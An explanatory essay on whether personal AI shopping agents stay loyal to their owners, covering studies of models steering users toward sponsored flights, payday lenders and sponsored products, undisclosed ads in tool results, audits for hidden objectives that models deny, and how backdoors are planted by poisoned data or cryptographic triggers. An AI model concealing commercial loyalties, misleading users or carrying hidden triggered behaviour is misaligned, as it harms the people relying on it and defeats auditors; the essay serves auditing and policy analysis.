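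These policies were written for chatbots, whose users see the answer and the ad together. An agent that buys a thermostat overnight may show its owner neither. The owner then depends on the vendor to keep its commercial interests out of the choice. Anthropic promises this most explicitly for advertisers, but its policy doesn't clearly rule out a preference for Anthropic's own products. Muse had no advertising at launch, though Meta was already exploring other ways to earn money from purchases.

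### The sponsored flight

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave when a company wants them to favour its sponsors. The researchers set up 23 models as assistants for a flight-booking company. The system prompt, which the company writes and the customer doesn't see, suggested prioritising airlines that the researchers chose at random for each trial. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost about half as much.

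Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, customers who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for those who seemed poor.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, but models often brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a customer who checked the facts would have found nothing wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship, so how loyal it appears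 depends on which behaviour is measured.

Instructing the model to be loyal doesn't reliably work. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, sometimes over 90% of the time.

The researchers themselves wrote the suggestion about sponsors. Their results show that a vendor would have to do little to make a model favour sponsors, but they are not evidence that any vendor has done so. The models they tested are also older than those behind Muse and dots.

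*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. Qwen3.6 35B, the successor to the model on Buterin's laptop, did so 73% of the time, so open-weight models aren't inherently more loyal. But an owner who runs one at home writes the system prompt, and no booking company can add a suggestion to it. This is probably the best loyalty argument for a home agent.

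Maier and colleagues also found that sponsored recommendations fell when the customer asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. The rate dropped to 1.0% on the open-weight models, and from 53% to zero on OpenAI's. An owner could add this request to the agent's standing rules. It may work because the price difference is hard to overlook in a table, but it can't help if the table omits the $90 thermostat.

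The results were worse when the product was harmful. The researchers used the system prompt to instruct models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe money problems. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000.

### Leaving something out

An agent can steer a purchase just by choosing what to ask. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) simulated shoppers choosing between two products, such as a more comfortable pair of headphones and a pair with longer battery life. One model asked the shopper a question, and a second model recommended a product based on the answer. The second model was not told which product had a sponsor.

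With a neutral question, the second model recommended the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). This didn't change when Li told the first model that the platform would benefit from a particular sale but instructed the model to stay helpful. The rate rose to 70% when Li told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's. For the thermostat, the agent might ask whether the owner cares more about the app or the colour, and never mention price.

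Another model then judged whether 20 of the recommendations that followed one-sided questions fitted the shoppers' answers. It approved all 20, although in five the shopper got a clearly worse product. An auditor who sees only the conversation and the purchase could make the same mistake, because the missing information isn't in the record.

Li's test was small and artificial, and the harmful version followed an explicit order to mislead. The milder instruction had no effect, which is somewhat reassuring but conflicts with Wu and colleagues' finding that models readily promoted flights. The tasks differed, so vendors can't assume that a commercial hint is harmless.

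### How shops influence the agent

A shop can steer an agent even when the agent's vendor has no interest in the sale. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that, in tests from September 2025, a "sponsored" tag on a shopping page cut one agent's odds of choosing a product by about 20%, while an "overall pick" tag multiplied them by almost nine. When the researchers told the agent to ignore position and prioritise price, the "overall pick" tag multiplied the odds by only about 1.3. Clear instructions from the owner can therefore help a lot, at least with some agents.

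Wording also matters. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an endorsement from an authority influenced GPT-4o about as much as a 20% difference in price, while a claim of scarcity had less influence than a 2% difference. A manufacturer can invent an endorsement at no cost. In the *Incumbent Advantage* experiments, invented clinical evidence reliably beat established brands.

Paid recommendations can also arrive through an agent's tools. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tool calls. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of ads on only 0.57% of the 101,363 public MCP servers they could access. The true share may be higher, because almost 160,000 other servers required a login. Only 9.3% of the ads they collected were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. The ads also changed when a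 query suggested the user wanted to buy something.

When the researchers could tell who had added an ad, it was usually the server's operator. A home agent could therefore pass on an undetected paid recommendation even if its model was fully aligned with the owner's interests. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP results carry a separate tag for each ad, giving the advertiser and the link's real destination. The owner's software could then display the tag regardless of what the model wrote. This would rely on operators to declare their ads honestly, though software could check the declarations against known commission links.

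### Do people resist a biased recommendation?

Labels on sponsored recommendations don't protect people very well, even when people see them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 people each chose a book. When sponsored books appeared in ordinary search results, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% did, and with an explicit label, 55.5% still did. Li notes that the persuaded readers weren't significantly more likely to prefer a dollar to their book, so the experiment didn't show that they were worse off.

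In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the sale.

Shoppers who use Walmart's Sparky have baskets almost 40% larger, but this difference is harder to interpret because shoppers choose when to use it. Lindsay Owens told CBS News that such data suggests some agents could be trying to get their users to spend more. The same difference could appear if shoppers used Sparky more often for large shops. Suppose a quick errand costs $50 and a weekly shop costs $100, with or without Sparky. If 30% of ordinary visits and 82% of Sparky visits are weekly shops, the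 average baskets are $65 and $91, a 40% difference without any extra purchases caused by Sparky.

Walmart could test whether Sparky increases spending by offering it to a random half of its customers and comparing everyone in the two halves, including those who ignored the offer. Even if Sparky increased spending, it might be reminding people to buy batteries they needed. Better evidence of upselling comes from an experiment described by the economics publication ProMarket, in which people who took shopping advice from ChatGPT tended to spend more without getting better products. That makes upselling by Sparky more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the 40% is due to upselling.

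### More purchases than anyone makes

A careful vendor could keep a bias small. Suppose a loyal agent would choose the sponsored one of two equally good thermostats 50% of the time, and a vendor raises this to 55%. The formula for detecting a substituted model also gives the number of choices needed to notice:

n ≈ 7.84 × [0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50] / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

An 80% chance of detecting the bias, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 1,500 choices by the suspect agent and as many by an agent known to be unbiased. An owner who delegated five purchases a week would need six years to complete the first group, and the vendor would surely have replaced the model by then. The owner would also have to find an unbiased agent for the comparison.

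Larger biases take fewer purchases to detect. If the agent chose the sponsored product 70% of the time, about 90 purchases in each group would be enough, or roughly four months of shopping. One owner might therefore catch a vendor that biases the agent heavily, but miss one that keeps the bias small.

The small bias could still be profitable. If an agent makes five purchases a week, the bias would add 13 sponsored purchases a year for each owner. At a $5 commission per purchase, that is $65 per owner, or $182 million a year across 2.8 million owners.

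### What pooled audits could do

A consumer group could collect 1,560 choices in days by opening test accounts, giving the agents identical requests and stopping before the payment. This would be better than asking owners to donate their purchase records, because owners want different things and have different budgets, so it would be hard to separate the agent's preferences from theirs. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ran a similar test of product advice, asking each of 117 real user questions three times in five settings, for a total of 1,755 observations.

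Their results also show why an audit has to test the product that owners use. When they sent the same question to ChatGPT's website and its API, the interface for software developers, the two answers shared only 12% of their cited web domains on average. ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews also often changed which products they recommended when asked again, so a single odd recommendation is not proof of bias.

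An auditor learns less from ten answers to the same question than from answers to ten different questions. If the auditor asks each question ten times and the answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the audit would need about 5,800 choices per group instead of 1,560.

The order of the options can easily hide or imitate a five-point bias. Agents in *A Cue's Hidden Price* chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, so auditors would have to shuffle the options. They would also have to control how much the agent reasons, because Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position influenced the final choice mostly when agents used less reasoning effort.

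Seemingly trivial software choices can also distort the results. In an early version of the test by Maier and colleagues, the model that classified the answers reached its output limit before giving a classification, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of about 65%. Groups that pool their results therefore need to share their code as well as describe their method.

They also need to trust one another. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers audits in which many organisations each contribute a small set of questions, and warns that some contributors might be employees or paid partners of the company under test. Discarding results that differ greatly from the rest is the obvious defence, but it would make the audit less representative if those results were honest, as they might be from a group that tests agents for blind users.

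Even a perfect audit would show only that the agent favours a product, not why. Auditors could check whether the preference appeared when a commission agreement began, or whether it exists only in countries where the agreement applies, but they would need to know who pays the vendor. Without that information, they could test 20 brands for favouritism, but they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A vendor might also recognise the test accounts and treat them better than real customers.

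### Objectives hidden on purpose

Most of these tests look for a bias that appears whenever the agent shops. A model with a hidden objective might behave well in nearly every test and deny having it when asked.

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how they trained a model to exploit the supposed flaws of reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

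Four teams that didn't know the objective then had three days to investigate the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data for clues, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The fourth team, like the owner of a hosted agent, could only send the model questions, and it didn't find the objective.

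This is encouraging for auditors with full access. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents about the flaws the model exploited. A vendor that had deliberately trained its model to favour a partner would be very unlikely to give auditors such evidence.

Anthropic later had automated investigators play the same game. A single investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Automation could make it practical to repeat audits after each model update, but at these success rates a clean report is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

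*AuditBench* (2026) extended the work to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. None of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked directly, so an owner who asks an agent whether it takes commissions learns very little from a "no". Some tools that seemed useful on their own did little to help an automated investigator, and models given extra training not to disclose their behaviour were harder to catch.

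### Backdoors and poisoned training data

The vendor might not know about the hidden behaviour either. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, and an attacker can publish some of it. A backdoor planted this way would do nothing until a trigger appeared, such as a particular phrase in a product description.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that only about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models had trained on far more clean text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when triggered. Favouring one thermostat while sounding impartial is a much more complex behaviour, and planting it might take more documents.

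Removing a backdoor can be harder than planting it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour from their largest models. Training the models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them instead to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

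In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues went further and proved that nobody can feasibly detect certain backdoors. Their two main results rest on different assumptions.

The first concerns a tester who can only send inputs to a model and see the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A dishonest trainer adds a hidden check to the model. If small details of an input form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like an honestly trained model. With the key, the trainer can turn almost any input into a trigger. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find one, and cryptographers believe this would take impossibly long. No practical number of test purchases would reveal the backdoor, so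 pooling wouldn't help.

The second result covers a tester who can also read all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to some simple kinds of model. In these models, the trainer draws some weights at random and learns the rest from data. A dishonest trainer can draw the random weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. To find the pattern, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers also believe to be infeasible. The proof assumes that the trainer controls the random draw and that the tester has only realistic computing power.

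The second proof doesn't cover the large language models behind personal agents, because their developers train nearly all of the weights. But relying on that gap would be risky. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor into a transformer, the type of network used in these models, that even people with the weights couldn't feasibly trigger without knowing the secret. An inspector might still notice the backdoor's unusual structure.

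These results rule out a test that could certify any model, from any trainer, as free of backdoors. They don't show that backdoors are common in practice, or that auditors can't catch the cruder ones. The harness can also limit the damage even if no one finds the backdoor. If it allows payments only to listed accounts, a model whose backdoor has been triggered can't send money to a criminal's unlisted account. But it can still buy the $130 thermostat, because that purchase breaks no rule.

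### What open weights add

With open weights, auditors can run as many tests as they like without the vendor recognising the tests. They can examine the model's internal activity, compare successive versions, and retrain a copy to see whether a suspicious behaviour disappears. One audit can benefit everyone who downloads the same file, whereas a vendor can change a hosted model the day after the auditors finish. Remote attestation could partly address this problem by showing that the hosted model is still the one they tested.

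Open weights don't include the training data, which also helped Anthropic's successful teams. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their data, partly for commercial and legal reasons. Publishing it, with enough detail for others to repeat the training, would help auditors search for poisoned documents and make it harder for a developer to tamper with the random weights. But repeating the training of a large model costs far more than a consumer group could afford, and few people could read more than a tiny fraction of the data.

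An owner who uses a well-studied open model has good reason to be more confident that it serves their interests, but no proof. Popularity is only weak evidence, since thousands of people can download a model without anyone examining it.

### A legal duty of loyalty

People have long had to trust agents they can't fully check. A client can't tell from a few transactions whether a lawyer or trustee is secretly serving someone else, so the law imposes a fiduciary duty on them. Broadly, they must put the client's interests first, avoid conflicts of interest the client hasn't agreed to, and take no secret profits. Courts can often order a fiduciary to hand over a secret profit even if the client can't prove a loss.

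Such a duty would largely avoid the need for 1,560 purchases. A court could order the vendor to produce its contracts, internal messages and system prompts, and a single undisclosed agreement to favour a thermostat for commission might be enough to prove a breach. The duty would also give employees who knew of such an agreement a clear reason to report it.

Zhang and colleagues want personal agents to act as fiduciaries and argue that a system built to maximise a platform's profit can't also be a trusted agent. Sally Hubbard, in the Open Markets Institute report *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, argues that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a company. The experiments with books and index funds suggest that the second option would be much weaker, because people followed biased advice even after disclosure.

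The duty would have to fall on the vendor because, as the attorney Douglas Wood told CBS News, nobody can sue the agent itself. Vendors might then ask owners to agree to conflicts of interest in terms of service that few people read, so the law would have to forbid some conflicts outright. In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper objection to similar proposals for social networks. They argued that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, which will regularly conflict with its duty to users if its revenue depends on advertising. The objection is weaker against a company that sells agent advocates for a flat fee, since it would earn the same whichever thermostat the owner bought.

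It is less clear who would owe the duty when someone assembles an agent at home. The developer of an open-weight model may be in another country and have no contract with the owner. The owner would depend mostly on independent tests of the model and on a harness that adds no commercial instructions.

Regulators are starting to require independent scrutiny of hosted assistants. At the end of August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that OpenAI must now address risks to consumers, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. The designation treats ChatGPT as a search engine, so it may not cover purchases a dot makes for its owner.

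Legal duties and testing would work better together. If vendors had to publish who pays them for sales, auditors could concentrate on those companies' products and avoid most false alarms. If an audit then found a suspicious preference, a court could demand the documents that explain it. Neither would help much against a preference that an outsider had planted in the training data, because there would be no contract to find and the vendor could truthfully deny knowing about it.
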